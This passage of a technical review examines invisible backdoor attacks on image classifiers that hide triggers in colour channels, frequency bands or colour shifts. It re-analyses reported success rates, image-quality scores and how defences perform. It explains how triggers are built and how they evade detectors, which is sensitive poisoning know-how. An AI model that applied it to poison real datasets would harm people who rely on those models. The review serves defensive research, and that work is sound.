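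Networks needed few examples to learn the pattern. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.1% of the training set, or 50 images, gave a high success rate, and 1% was enough on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The trigger also worked when it covered only part of the image. With the trigger in nine of an image's 49 blocks, the attack succeeded on 90.6% of ImageNet images and 99.9% of PubFig images. With four blocks, it succeeded on only 15.5% and 9.6%. This fits the earlier argument that a network adds up weak evidence from many pixels.

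These results show one form of transfer, since a pattern designed in the chroma channels still works after conversion to RGB, on networks trained on RGB. The team did not test what happens when a victim converts the images to another colour space before training.

### Chroma compared with RGB

Wang and colleagues also added the same two waves to the red, green and blue channels to test whether chroma was the right place for the trigger. They conclude that the RGB version is less effective and changes the pictures more. Their figures support the first claim but mostly contradict the second.

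| Dataset | Channels | Attack success rate | PSNR | SSIM | Inception-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Chroma | 99.25% | 40.9 dB | 0.995 | 0.017 |
| GTSRB | RGB | 92.05% | 45.8 dB | 0.995 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10 | Chroma | 99.97% | 40.9 dB | 0.995 | 0.135 |
| CIFAR-10 | RGB | 95.99% | 45.7 dB | 0.997 | 0.046 |
| ImageNet | Chroma | 99.38% | 37.7 dB | 0.727 | 0.020 |
| ImageNet | RGB | 95.46% | 40.4 dB | 0.784 | 0.045 |
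| PubFig | Chroma | 99.83% | 37.7 dB | 0.802 | 0.213 |
| PubFig | RGB | 99.25% | 41.3 dB | 0.861 | 0.282 |

The last column measures how much the trigger changes the probabilities predicted by Inception, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Lower scores are better. RGB has better PSNR than chroma on all four datasets, and equal or better SSIM. Its Inception-based score is better on GTSRB and CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNet and PubFig.

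The PSNR figures also reveal what the RGB version did. In its standard form, the DCT preserves the sum of squares: if an attacker changes some coefficients, the squared changes to the pixels add up to the same total as the squared changes to the coefficients. Two increases of 30 in a block of 1,024 pixels therefore give a mean squared error of

(30² + 30²) / 1,024 = 1.76

and a PSNR of 10 · log₁₀(255² / 1.76), or 45.7 dB. This is the reported value for RGB on CIFAR-10, and it fits one pattern added equally to red, green and blue, which changes only luminance. The "RGB" trigger is thus a brightness trigger, and the experiment compares colour with brightness.

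The comparison uses triggers of unequal strength, though. The chroma trigger's PSNR of 40.9 dB corresponds to a mean squared error of 5.3, three times that of the brightness trigger. Most of the gap comes from the colour conversion. Adding a pattern *p* to both Cb and Cr changes red by 1.402 *p*, green by −1.058 *p* and blue by 1.772 *p*, for a mean squared change of 2.08 *p*². That predicts an error of 3.65, or 42.5 dB, and rounding probably accounts for much of the rest. The network takes RGB values as input, so the chroma trigger gave it a considerably stronger signal. To match the chroma trigger's error, the brightness trigger would need coefficients of about 52 instead of 30.

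Wang and colleagues suggest that RGB does worse because frequencies are "more messy" in those channels. That may be partly right, since photographs usually have more fine detail in brightness than in colour, and this detail could mask a brightness pattern. But the difference in strength is a simpler explanation, and the main comparison can't distinguish between them.

The same tables include chroma triggers with only one wave, which have a smaller error and allow a fairer comparison with brightness. On ImageNet, the middle-frequency wave alone has a PSNR of 40.5 dB, almost the same as the two-wave brightness trigger at 40.4 dB. It succeeded on 99.75% of images, against 95.46% for brightness, and the high-frequency wave alone succeeded on 99.14%. These results hint at an advantage for chroma, but on PubFig the single chroma waves succeeded on 97.86% and 99.93% of images, one below and one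 above the 99.25% for brightness. The triggers also differ in their number of waves, and each figure seems to come from one training run, so the evidence for an advantage is weak.

A third version added the waves to Y, U and V together. It was about as successful as the chroma-only version, but its PSNR was only 36.5 dB on CIFAR-10 and 25.7 dB on GTSRB. The waves alone should give about 39 dB on both. An error as large as the one on GTSRB must have another cause, possibly overflow. If software stores a luminance slightly above 255 as a number near 0, a white pixel turns black, and one such pixel in 400 would be enough to explain the GTSRB score. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how visible a brightness wave is.

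### The colour conversion in print and in practice

The equations that the paper labels "YUV" are those of YIQ, with two apparent sign errors. The V coefficients, printed as 0.212, −0.523 and −0.311, must sum to zero, which they do only if the last one is positive. Converting a mid-grey pixel (128, 128, 128) to YUV and back with the printed equations turns it bright blue (79, 179, 255), so the experiments cannot have used them.

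*An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, the 2022 conference version by Wang, Yao and colleagues, repeats the headline averages. Its supplement repeats the faulty equations and the claim that RGB changes the pictures more.

The supplement's results for smaller blocks help identify which conversion the team used. Smaller blocks make the trigger stronger, because the same two increases are spread over fewer pixels. With 8 × 8 blocks, the PSNR should be 30.5 dB under the JPEG equations and 30.4 dB under YUV proper. The reported values are 30.4 dB on GTSRB and 30.3 dB on CIFAR-10. The inverse equations as printed would give 27.9 dB, and YIQ with its signs corrected would give 32.7 dB. The experiments therefore almost certainly used YCbCr or YUV proper, and the misprints don't undermine the results. However, the misprints would mislead anyone who rebuilt the attack from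 the equations instead of using the team's code. That code has been public since July 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Implementation of An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*.

### Coarse and fine waves

Wang and colleagues also moved the trigger to other frequencies.

| Frequency index | Success on GTSRB | Success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | 81.49% | 84.16% |
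| (4, 4) | 44.71% | 70.85% |
| (8, 8) | 77.11% | 13.72% |
| (8, 20) | 94.63% | 96.91% |
| (12, 12) | 96.65% | 90.36% |
| (12, 16) | 91.75% | 99.36% |
| (20, 20) | 95.21% | 99.71% |
| (24, 24) | 94.27% | 99.58% |
| (28, 28) | 98.73% | 99.94% |

Fine waves worked better than coarse ones on both datasets. Clean accuracy was also lowest with the three coarsest waves, falling to 82.8% on CIFAR-10 at (8, 8). This supports the earlier prediction that fine chroma patterns, the hardest for people to see, are among the easiest for a network to learn.

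The trend is uneven among the coarse waves. On CIFAR-10, the attack almost completely failed at (8, 8), with a success rate of 13.72%, but succeeded on 71% of images at the coarser (4, 4). On GTSRB, (8, 8) worked much better. No obvious property of the wave explains this. The team reports no repeat runs, so the 13.72% could reflect a single training run in which the model failed to learn the trigger. The row for (2, 6) is also uncertain, because the accompanying text lists (8, 16) instead.

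The gap between middle and high frequencies was wider in a clean-label version of the attack on CIFAR-10. In this version, the team raised the coefficients by 50 instead of 30. Before adding the trigger, they also made adversarial changes to the poisoned images, a technique from earlier clean-label work that makes the object a less reliable clue to the label.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | PSNR |
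|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma, both waves | 84.90% | 97.69% | 36.0 dB |
| Chroma, middle frequency only | 85.62% | 53.33% | 37.8 dB |
| Chroma, high frequency only | 85.41% | 94.89% | 37.8 dB |
| RGB, both waves | 85.80% | 91.42% | 40.5 dB |

When the original labels were changed, the middle frequency alone reached 99.90%. In the harder setting it succeeded on about half of the images, while the high frequency lost only five points. RGB did better than the middle chroma wave despite its smaller error, so putting a pattern in chroma does not by itself make it easy to learn.

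If the poisoning rate was still 5% of the whole training set, the clean-label attack required the trigger in half of the target class (2,500 of 5,000 pictures), which makes it more demanding than its success rate suggests. The PSNR scores seem to measure the trigger alone, because two increases of 50 in RGB already give 41.2 dB, which leaves little room within 40.5 dB for the adversarial changes. If so, someone inspecting the training data would have seen pictures altered more heavily than the scores suggest. CTRL, a later attack on networks that learn without labels, reuses this kind of trigger.

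### Tests against defences

FTrojan evaded most of the defences that Wang and colleagues tried, largely because its trigger is faint and covers the whole image. In Neural Cleanse, one of these defences, an anomaly score above 2 suggests a backdoor. The backdoored models scored 1.62 on GTSRB and 1.85 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.33 and 1.25 for clean models. Both backdoored models therefore passed, although the CIFAR-10 score was close to the limit and the team reports only one score per dataset.

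STRIP did worse than guessing on GTSRB, where it caught 2% of triggered images and wrongly rejected 4.1% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught 22.6% and wrongly rejected 11%. STRIP's blending weakens a pattern that changes values by a few levels and covers it with new detail, so the trigger stops working and STRIP doesn't detect it.

The defence Februus tries to remove a trigger by cutting out the region that Grad-CAM highlights and filling the gap with generated content. The heat maps for FTrojan images had no unusual hot spot, and Februus removed large parts of the images. The attack still succeeded on 73% of GTSRB images and 77% of CIFAR-10 images, while clean accuracy fell to 22% and 11%. ABS, another defence, stimulates individual neurons to find any that force a particular prediction, then tries to reconstruct a trigger from them. Its reconstructed triggers never worked on the backdoored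 CIFAR-10 model, so ABS did not flag the model.

Neural attention distillation (NAD) tries to remove a backdoor by retraining the network to match a copy trained further on clean data. It barely affected FTrojan. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate went from 99.8% to 99.4%, while clean accuracy fell by three points. On GTSRB, the success rate stayed above 98%.

Smoothing the training images was much more effective. The team used three filters. A Gaussian filter blurs each pixel with its neighbours, a Wiener filter adjusts the amount of smoothing to the local detail, and BM3D removes noise by averaging similar patches.

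| Filter | GTSRB: attack success | GTSRB: accuracy lost | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 3 × 3 | 8.45% | 6.39 points | 26.38% | 17.40 points |
| Gaussian, 5 × 5 | 6.40% | 8.00 points | 19.48% | 33.91 points |
| Wiener, 3 × 3 | 3.54% | 4.33 points | 9.16% | 16.88 points |
| Wiener, 5 × 5 | 3.08% | 7.41 points | 5.84% | 26.08 points |
| BM3D, σ = 0.5 | 4.42% | 4.89 points | 15.84% | 4.78 points |
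| BM3D, σ = 1.0 | 10.82% | 5.67 points | 19.33% | 5.72 points |

Wang and colleagues read these results as a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and protection. The filters did lower accuracy, especially the simple blurs on CIFAR-10, where three pixels are almost a tenth of the picture's width. But BM3D cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 16% while lowering accuracy by less than five points, which some defenders would accept. The tests also don't show that the loss is unavoidable. These filters smoothed the whole picture, although the trigger is only in chroma, and the loss of brightness detail may account for much of the drop in accuracy. If the team left the test images sharp, their mismatch with the blurred training images would have lowered accuracy further.

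The team also tried to find poisoned images by applying three general outlier-detection methods to the images' DCT coefficients. Only 5–6% of the images these methods ranked as most unusual were poisoned. Since 5% of all the images were poisoned, the methods did no better than picking at random.

### Later tests by other teams

Other researchers have reproduced FTrojan's high success rate. In *DCInject* (2026), which presents a rival attack, FTrojan succeeded on 99.88% of CIFAR-10 images, close to the original 99.97%.

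FTrojan is now easier to detect. *SCR* (2026) compares nine methods for finding poisoned training images in three settings, each with FTrojan's trigger in 5% of the images. In 23 of the 27 tests, the method caught more than 90% of the poisoned images. The methods usually flagged about 5% of clean images or fewer, although one flagged 35% in one setting. Two methods caught no poisoned images in one setting but at least 98.8% in the other two, so a defender who relied on one of them could still miss the attack.

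Several of these methods, including SCAn, Beatrix and SPECTRE, examine the features that a trained network computes from each image, whereas the original outlier tests examined only the image's frequencies. Tran and colleagues likewise could identify poisoned images from a network's internal features but not from raw pixels.

Compression is a more basic obstacle because it can destroy the trigger before training begins. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) compressed both poisoned and clean images, as people often do when storing or sharing a dataset, and trained networks on the decompressed images. With neural-network compression, FTrojan's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 12.5% for ResNet18 and 10.7% for MobileNetV2, a smaller network. Four other compression methods, including JPEG 2000, gave 11.9–13.1%. A model with no backdoor can score about 10%, so the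 backdoor had almost disappeared on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, the success rates with neural-network compression were higher, at 30.6% for ResNet18 and 16.1% for MobileNetV2.

Li and colleagues were promoting their own attack, designed to survive compression, but the result agrees with the smoothing tests. Lossy compression saves space largely by discarding fine detail, which is where FTrojan puts its trigger. Two other faint attacks did better on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, where WaNet kept a success rate of 77.6% and BppAttack 44.2%. With MobileNetV2, their success rates fell to 16.7% and 13.1%, so their advantage depends heavily on the network.

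An attacker who controls the compression can recover most of the lost success. Li and colleagues made the encoder store more detail in the parts of each picture with strong high frequencies, which raised FTrojan's success rate with ResNet18 to 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and 89.3% on GTSRB. Some of that effect came from the altered compression. In a separate check, the attack succeeded on 83.8% of images with the trigger and 42.1% without it.

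The recovered trigger was also hard to detect from the images alone. A simple detector trained on image frequencies told poisoned from clean images with a balanced accuracy of 58.7%, where guessing gives 50%. However, when Li and colleagues re-saved the GTSRB images as ordinary JPEG files, the trigger's success rate fell to 25.6% at a quality setting of 90 and 17.9% at the default of 75.

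## Wavelet triggers in the chroma channels, 2024 and 2025

FTrojan's waves fill every block of an image evenly. Later attacks on chroma decompose the image differently. Wavelets sort its detail by size and position, and singular value decomposition sorts it by how much it contributes to the whole. DEBA (2024) uses singular value decomposition, HCBA (2025) uses wavelets, and CCIBA (2025) uses both. In their main experiments, all three attacks put the trigger in 10% of the training images, twice FTrojan's share.

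### Sorting detail by size

A discrete wavelet transform splits an image into a half-size copy and the detail needed to restore the original. The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, takes pixels in squares of four. If the top row of a square is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the transform computes

average: (a + b + c + d) / 2

left minus right: (a − b + c − d) / 2

top minus bottom: (a + b − c − d) / 2

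diagonal: (a − b − c + d) / 2

A square with 101 and 105 above 103 and 99 becomes 204, 0, 2 and −4. These four numbers are enough to recover the pixels exactly. Collecting each kind of number across the image gives four sub-bands, each half the original width and height. The averages form the LL sub-band and the diagonal differences form HH, where L stands for low frequency and H for high. The other two are LH and HL.

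Applying the transform again to LL gives a coarser set of sub-bands, including HH2. In a 32 × 32 image, HH holds diagonal patterns with about two to four pixels per cycle, and HH2 holds those with about four to eight. Each value affects only a small patch of the image. With the Haar wavelet, raising one HH2 value by 4 raises half the pixels in a 4 × 4 patch by one level and lowers the other half by one level.

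### Sorting detail by weight

Singular value decomposition treats one channel of an image as a table of numbers, *A*, and writes it as a sum of layers:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each *u* holds one number for each row of pixels, and each *v* holds one for each column. A layer's value at any pixel is the product of its singular value σ, the entry of *u* for that pixel's row, and the entry of *v* for its column. The layers are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest.

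A picture of vertical stripes needs only one layer, whereas a diagonal edge or an irregular texture needs many. A 32 × 32 channel has at most 32 layers, and in most photographs the first few contain nearly all of the picture. Removing a layer causes a total squared error of exactly σ², so the last layers, whose σ is smallest, can be replaced with little error.

### DEBA: detail from a picture of a cat

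Chen and Xu (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack Through Singular Value Decomposition*, use this property to hide a trigger. Their attacker removes the last *k* layers from each channel of an image and inserts the last *k* layers of a trigger image, a photograph of a cat:

poisoned image = original − its last *k* layers + the cat's last *k* layers

DEBA uses the same layers of the cat image every time, so it adds a fixed, faint pattern to every image, much as FTrojan does. It also removes some of the image's own detail, and a network could learn to detect the missing detail instead of the added pattern. Chen and Xu did not test the two changes separately.

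They compared a version that alters red, green and blue with one that alters only U and V. The table gives their results with ResNet18.

| Dataset | Channels | Layers replaced | Attack success rate | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RGB | 16 of 32 | 99.99% | 35.2 dB | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | Chroma | 26 of 32 | 99.97% | 37.0 dB | 0.993 |
| GTSRB | RGB | 33 of 64 | 100.00% | 38.0 dB | 0.992 |
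| GTSRB | Chroma | 41 of 64 | 99.98% | 44.8 dB | 0.998 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | RGB | 33 of 64 | 99.95% | 32.7 dB | 0.963 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | Chroma | 52 of 64 | 99.93% | 40.1 dB | 0.994 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) | RGB | 163 of 224 | 99.77% | 34.4 dB | 0.913 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) | Chroma | 207 of 224 | 99.94% | 36.6 dB | 0.978 |

The chroma version replaces more layers but changes the picture less. Its mean squared error is between 18% and 66% of the RGB version's. Colour usually varies more smoothly than brightness in photographs, so the later chroma layers contain very little. The chroma version also has lower LPIPS scores on three datasets. The paper gives its score on GTSRB as 4.9779, but no other score in the comparison exceeds 0.32, so a factor of 10⁻⁵ is probably missing.

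These results favour chroma more clearly than FTrojan's did, but they don't show how faint each version could be and still work. Every success rate is close to 100%, as it was for the visible BadNets patch in the same experiments. On CIFAR-10, the RGB version still succeeded on 99.88% of images when Chen and Xu lowered *k* from 16 to 12, the smallest value they tried. The RGB trigger may therefore have been much stronger than necessary, which would have lowered its PSNR.

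The attack also worked with fewer poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the RGB version succeeded on more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images, and at 4% it came close to 100% on the other three datasets. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point on most datasets, but by 0.9–1.8 points on Tiny-ImageNet, depending on the network and the version. Chen and Xu's claim that the loss stays below one point is therefore true for most datasets but not for every result on Tiny-ImageNet.

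The DEBA paper's abstract claims that the attack resists existing defences, but the paper describes no experiments with defences. *Dynamic Backdoor Attack Based on Adversarial Optimization in Singular Value Space* (2026) continues work on this kind of trigger, but optimises the trigger instead of copying it from a chosen picture.

### HCBA: an alternating pattern in a middle band

HCBA (high-frequency chroma backdoor attack) applies two rounds of a wavelet transform to U and V. It uses the Daubechies 2 wavelet, which works like the Haar wavelet but has longer, overlapping filters. The attacker adds a pattern of alternating positive and negative values to HH2 in both channels, then reverses the steps to get an RGB image. The pattern's strength setting, α, is 0.8 in the main experiments.

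The HCBA paper mostly describes the trigger as high-frequency, but its discussion of the results credits a "low-frequency injection strategy" and places most of the change in low-frequency regions. Neither label fits well, because HH2 is a middle band, with about four to eight pixels per cycle. FTrojan's middle-frequency wave, at 4.3 pixels per cycle, falls within this band, while its high-frequency wave has half as many pixels per cycle.

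The designers tested HCBA on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with ResNet18. They report its success rate as above 98.5% in some places and as an average of 98.5% in others. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The triggered images had an SSIM of 0.998 and a PSNR of 45.09 dB, which corresponds to a mean squared error of about 2.0, compared with 5.3 for FTrojan's default trigger on the same two datasets. The PSNR was about 9 dB higher than that of the next-best attack in the comparison, which means the squared error was about one-eighth as large. The designers call this a 25% improvement, but that figure treats the logarithmic decibel scale as linear.

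The effect of trigger strength, α, on the success rate is less clear. One passage puts the rate below 60% when α is under 0.2, but another gives 94.6% for α between 0.1 and 0.4. The rate then dips to 90.7% at 0.5 and settles at about 98.3% above 0.8. The designers suggest that at 0.5 the network partly treats the trigger as noise. That doesn't explain why weaker triggers did better, and the dip may simply reflect variation between training runs.

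### Whether the comparisons matched trigger strength

The HCBA experiments also tested the pattern in red, green and blue, and in Y, U and V together. At equal α, chroma alone did not have the highest success rate, but it was preferred for its better PSNR and SSIM. In contrast, Wang and colleagues found that FTrojan had a higher success rate but a lower PSNR in chroma than in RGB.

Both teams kept the strength setting constant, but the resulting change in the picture depends on which channels carry the trigger. Adding a pattern *p* to red, green and blue gives a mean squared change of *p*². With the JPEG equations, adding it to both chroma channels gives 2.08 *p*², and adding it to luminance as well gives 4.49 *p*². The PSNR for chroma should therefore be 3.2 dB below that for RGB and 3.3 dB above that for all three YUV channels.

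FTrojan's CIFAR-10 scores follow this order, but chroma comes first in HCBA's. HCBA's RGB version must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how the code scaled the pattern or handled values outside the valid range.

The FTrojan and HCBA results both fit the rule that networks learn larger changes more easily, so they conflict less than they appear to. FTrojan's chroma trigger changed the image more than its RGB trigger did and succeeded more often. HCBA's chroma trigger made a smaller change than the alternatives and did not have the highest success rate. Neither result is good evidence that chroma itself helps or hinders learning. A fairer test would give each version of the trigger the same squared error and poison few enough images to keep success rates well below 100%.

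### CCIBA: both tools together

CCIBA (chromatic channel-based implicit backdoor attack) first applies one round of the Haar transform to the U and V channels of both the original image and a trigger image. It then applies singular value decomposition to the LL and HH sub-bands and, as in DEBA, replaces the original's last *k* layers with those of the trigger image. A 32 × 32 image has 16 × 16 sub-bands, and CCIBA replaces eight of their 16 layers. For the 64 × 64 images in Tiny-ImageNet, it replaces 24 of 32.

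CCIBA was compared with BadNets, Blended and BppAttack, using ResNet18 on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was well above that of BadNets, slightly above that of Blended and close to that of BppAttack. On CIFAR-100, Blended had a slightly higher success rate and clean accuracy than CCIBA. On Tiny-ImageNet, CCIBA matched BppAttack's success rate, and its clean accuracy was nearly 10% higher.

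The lead over BadNets may be due to a weak baseline. BadNets succeeded on 99.99% of CIFAR-10 images in Chen and Xu's experiments, which also used ResNet18 and a 10% poisoning rate.

The designers also tested each sub-band on CIFAR-10. Combining LL and HH gave a higher success rate than using LL, LH, HL or HH alone, while LH alone had the highest clean accuracy by a small margin. The designers attribute the combination's higher success rate to its mix of coarse structure and fine detail. However, each version replaced the same number of layers per sub-band, so the combination replaced twice as many in total, and its advantage could come from a stronger trigger. A fair test would compare four replaced layers in each of LL and HH with eight in one of them. Matching the combination's total of 16 layers in a single sub-band wouldn't help, because that would replace the whole sub-band.

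In another test, the designers replaced two, four, six or eight layers in both LL and HH. Eight gave a higher success rate than six and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.03%, so they chose eight.

### Six observers and very small pictures

CCIBA's designers paired 100 clean images with triggered copies and asked six people to pick out the triggered image in each pair. They concluded that people find the trigger hard to perceive.

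Showing the images in pairs makes this a stricter test than BppAttack's, in which 40 people judged images one at a time. If each of the six people judged every pair, they gave 600 answers, and chance would move the overall score by only about two percentage points either side of 50%. The test could therefore detect a trigger that most of the six could see.

The six observers' answers are much weaker evidence about people in general. Even if none of the six could see the trigger, the upper 95% confidence limit for the share of people who could is 39%. More answers from the same six people would not reduce that uncertainty. The paper also doesn't specify how large the pictures appeared or how far away the observers sat.

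At a CIFAR-10 picture's natural size, HCBA's diagonal waves in HH2 have roughly 11–21 cycles per degree, too fine for such a faint colour difference to be visible. Enlarging the picture to 10 cm, as in the earlier examples, lowers their frequency to about 0.6–1.1 cycles per degree, where colour vision is close to its most sensitive.

HCBA's designers write that people could hardly tell the triggered images from the originals, but they don't describe a procedure or say how many people viewed the images. They also assume that people notice a chroma change only when it exceeds 7.5, although the true threshold depends on how fine the pattern is.

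Results on tiny pictures also may not hold for ordinary photographs, which have larger areas of clear sky or plain wall. 张, 夏 and colleagues (2026), in *面向深度神经网络的相位偏移隐蔽后门攻击策略研究*, describe a related attack that shifts fine waves in the chroma channels. They warn that a pattern in only one channel leaves coloured stripes, which people easily notice on a smooth background. They therefore alter both Cb and Cr, as HCBA and CCIBA alter both U and V. They argue that the colours then mix into a nearly neutral grey.

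The colour equations don't support that argument. Changing chroma while holding luminance fixed always changes the colour, so it cannot produce a grey pattern on a grey background. For example, adding the same wave to Cb and Cr makes the picture alternate between faint magenta and faint green. The eye may blend these colours if the pattern is fine enough, but it may also do so when the pattern is in only one channel.

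### How the triggers fared against defences

Neural Cleanse detected both wavelet attacks at their normal strength by the usual threshold, an anomaly score of 2, which 张 and colleagues also use. The HCBA paper reports scores between 2 and 3 on both datasets at α = 0.8. CCIBA's scores were in the same range on all three datasets when the attack replaced half of the layers, its default for 32 × 32 images. Both papers call scores in this range suspicious and treat only a score above 3 as proof of a backdoor.

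Both attacks scored below 2 when their designers weakened the triggers. HCBA needed α = 0.2, where the conflicting figures leave its success rate uncertain. CCIBA had to limit replacement to two of 16 layers. Its designers claim that an attacker can adjust the strength to keep the attack effective while avoiding detection. But in their own CIFAR-10 tests, the attack succeeded more often with eight layers than with fewer, so the best success rate and the score below 2 come from different settings.

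CCIBA seems to do much better against spectral signatures and SPECTRE. The table shows the share of poisoned images each method caught and the share of clean images it wrongly flagged.

| Dataset | Spectral signatures: caught | Spectral signatures: wrongly flagged | SPECTRE: caught | SPECTRE: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 16.67% | 1.42% | 16.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.5% | 15.89% | 6.18% | 15.86% |
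| Tiny-ImageNet | 0% | 14.99% | 10.53% | 15.47% |

Both methods did worse than discarding images at random, which would catch about 15% of the poisoned ones. The CCIBA paper concludes that the attack hides its features well, but the high poisoning rate could also explain the result. Spectral signatures looks for a small group of unusual images within a class, and here the triggered images outnumber the genuine ones. On CIFAR-10, poisoning a random 10% of the training set puts 5,000 triggered images in the target class alongside about 4,500 genuine ones. On CIFAR-100 there are 5,000 alongside about 450, and on Tiny-ImageNet 10,000 alongside about 450.

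The genuine images are then the unusual ones, so the method flags them instead. A visible patch might have gone undetected for the same reason. At a poisoning rate of 1%, triggered images would make up only about 9% of the target class on CIFAR-10, which would be a much fairer test of both methods.

Grad-CAM's heat maps looked normal for both attacks, as they did for FTrojan, whose trigger also covers the whole picture.

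HCBA's designers also smoothed the images before training. A 3 × 3 Gaussian filter greatly reduced the attack's success but also lowered clean accuracy considerably. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, had a smaller effect on both. A Wiener filter gave inconsistent protection and greatly reduced accuracy. The designers judge smoothing inadequate as a defence, partly because a 1 × 1 Gaussian filter hardly affected the attack. But a 1 × 1 filter leaves the image unchanged, because it averages each pixel only with itself.

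HCBA's designers list JPEG compression and colour-space conversion among the weaknesses of earlier triggers, but report no test of HCBA against either. Like FTrojan's designers, they didn't try smoothing only the chroma channels.

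## One colour shift applied to the whole image

The attacks in the last two sections hide a fine pattern in each image. In *Color Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023) instead shifted the colour of every pixel by the same amount, which gives the whole image a colour cast. They accepted a much larger change to the image because they wanted a trigger that would survive compression and resizing, which destroy many fainter triggers.

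The trigger is three numbers, *t* = (t₁, t₂, t₃), one for each coordinate of a colour space. The attacker converts an image to that space, adds *t* to every pixel, and converts it back. In the main experiments, the attacker did this to 5% of the training images and relabelled them as the first class in the dataset. The attacker only supplies data and doesn't know which network the victim will train.

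### Searching for a shift

A large shift makes pictures look odd, while a small one is hard for a network to learn. To find a compromise, Jiang and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, which improves a group of candidate solutions by trial and error. The search starts with 200 random shifts, called particles. In each of 20 rounds, every particle moves according to

v ← 0.1 v + 2 r₁ (own best − t) + 2 r₂ (swarm's best − t)

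t ← t + v

Here *v* is the particle's velocity, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The update pulls each particle towards the best shift it has found so far and the best shift any particle has found. The method needs no gradients from the victim's network.

Training a full network for each candidate would take too long, so the attacker trains a surrogate for the victim's network for five passes through the data and measures its loss on the triggered images. A low loss means that the surrogate has quickly learned to link the shift to the attacker's class. The search scored 4,000 candidates in 1.8 hours for CIFAR-10 and 3.8 hours for ImageNet, or about 1.6 and 3.4 seconds per candidate, so the surrogates probably trained on a small part of the data.

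Three penalties discourage large changes to the picture:

e₁ = max(0, 20 − PSNR)

e₂ = max(0, 0.9 − SSIM)

e₃ = max(0, LPIPS − 0.02)

The *Appendix for Color Backdoor* (2023) swaps the first two limits, which must be a mistake because SSIM cannot exceed 1. The order above matches the settings that Jiang, Li and colleagues give in *Rethinking the Design of Backdoor Triggers and Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), a longer journal version of the work.

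The attacker adds the penalties, weighting each by its share of the swarm's total violations. Jiang and colleagues intended this to balance the three measures, but it probably makes PSNR dominate the sum, because PSNR violations can run to several decibels while SSIM and LPIPS violations are usually fractions of 1. The other two limits still matter because any shift that meets all three ranks above any that breaks one.

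Networks learned shifts chosen at random, but the swarm search found more effective ones. Random shifts succeeded on 84–92% of triggered images across four datasets, compared with 96–99.7% for those from the search. A grid search, which tries evenly spaced shifts, did better than the swarm search on three of the four datasets but took about three times as long.

### Six colour spaces

Jiang and colleagues repeated the attack in six colour spaces, including XYZ and LUV. XYZ describes a colour by three weighted sums of light intensity. LUV, like Lab, is designed to make equal numerical steps look like equal changes in colour. The table shows the attack success rates from the paper's appendix.

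| Colour space of the shift | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 90.32% | 92.83% | 99.34% | 93.44% |
| HSV | 94.26% | 93.15% | 96.04% | 91.02% |
| Lab | 97.44% | 96.74% | 97.94% | 93.43% |
| YCbCr | 93.50% | 82.95% | 97.22% | 96.71% |
| XYZ | 99.16% | 97.84% | 96.68% | 98.08% |
| LUV | 97.55% | 96.27% | 99.70% | 98.16% |

Ordinary image classifiers learned the trigger in every case. FTrojan had shown that a trigger designed in another colour space still works after conversion to RGB, and this experiment extends that result to HSV, Lab and LUV, whose conversions to RGB are nonlinear. Neither this experiment nor FTrojan's tests covered what happens if the victim converts the images before training.

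The table is poor evidence that some colour spaces suit the attack better than others. Results for RGB and YCbCr differ by up to 9.9 points (on CIFAR-100), even though the attacker can use the same triggers in both. Because the conversion between them is linear, a constant shift in one is a constant shift in the other. With the JPEG equations, for example, adding 10 to Y, Cb and Cr adds 24.0 to red, subtracts 0.6 from green and adds 27.7 to blue. A perfect search would find the same best shift in both spaces, apart from small effects of rounding and clipping.

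The gap must therefore come from the search or from chance differences between training runs. The search begins with positive values for all three coordinates. In RGB, every initial candidate therefore brightens the picture, whereas in YCbCr the initial candidates also push colours towards purple. Particles can move to negative values later, but 20 rounds may be too few to remove the effect of their starting values.

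The shift can also alter luminance, so Color Backdoor isn't strictly a chroma attack. YCbCr, Lab and LUV each have a brightness coordinate that the search can change, and none of the penalties keeps luminance fixed. Even the HSV results are weak evidence about hue, because the trigger may have worked mainly by changing saturation or value.

A change in brightness alone can be enough to trigger a backdoor. The appendix describes an attack on greyscale images, where only brightness can be shifted. It succeeded on 99.3% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and 99.6% of the clothing pictures in FashionMNIST.

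### Natural-looking pictures

A PSNR limit of 20 dB is loose because it allows a root-mean-square error of 25.5 levels (255 / 10), a tenth of the full range. The tint from the first section, (0, −2, +9), has an error of 5.3 levels. The limit allows more than 100 times the squared error of FTrojan's default trigger on CIFAR-10.

The YCbCr example above has a PSNR of 21.6 dB, so it falls within the limit. It would turn the light brown pixel (150, 110, 70) into a dusty pink, (174, 109, 98). On mid-grey, the CIEDE2000 difference is about 16, and people can notice a difference of around 1. The SSIM and LPIPS limits might rule out this shift for some pictures, but uniform changes lower SSIM only slightly.

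Jiang and colleagues claim only that the pictures look natural. In their conference slides, they call the shift "imperceptible to the defender who has no knowledge of the original image". They relied on example pictures and the three computed scores, and tested no human viewers. When explaining why one defence fails, they write that triggered and original images have "two extremely different color styles". The two statements are compatible if a viewer sees only the triggered image and mistakes the colour cast for ordinary lighting.

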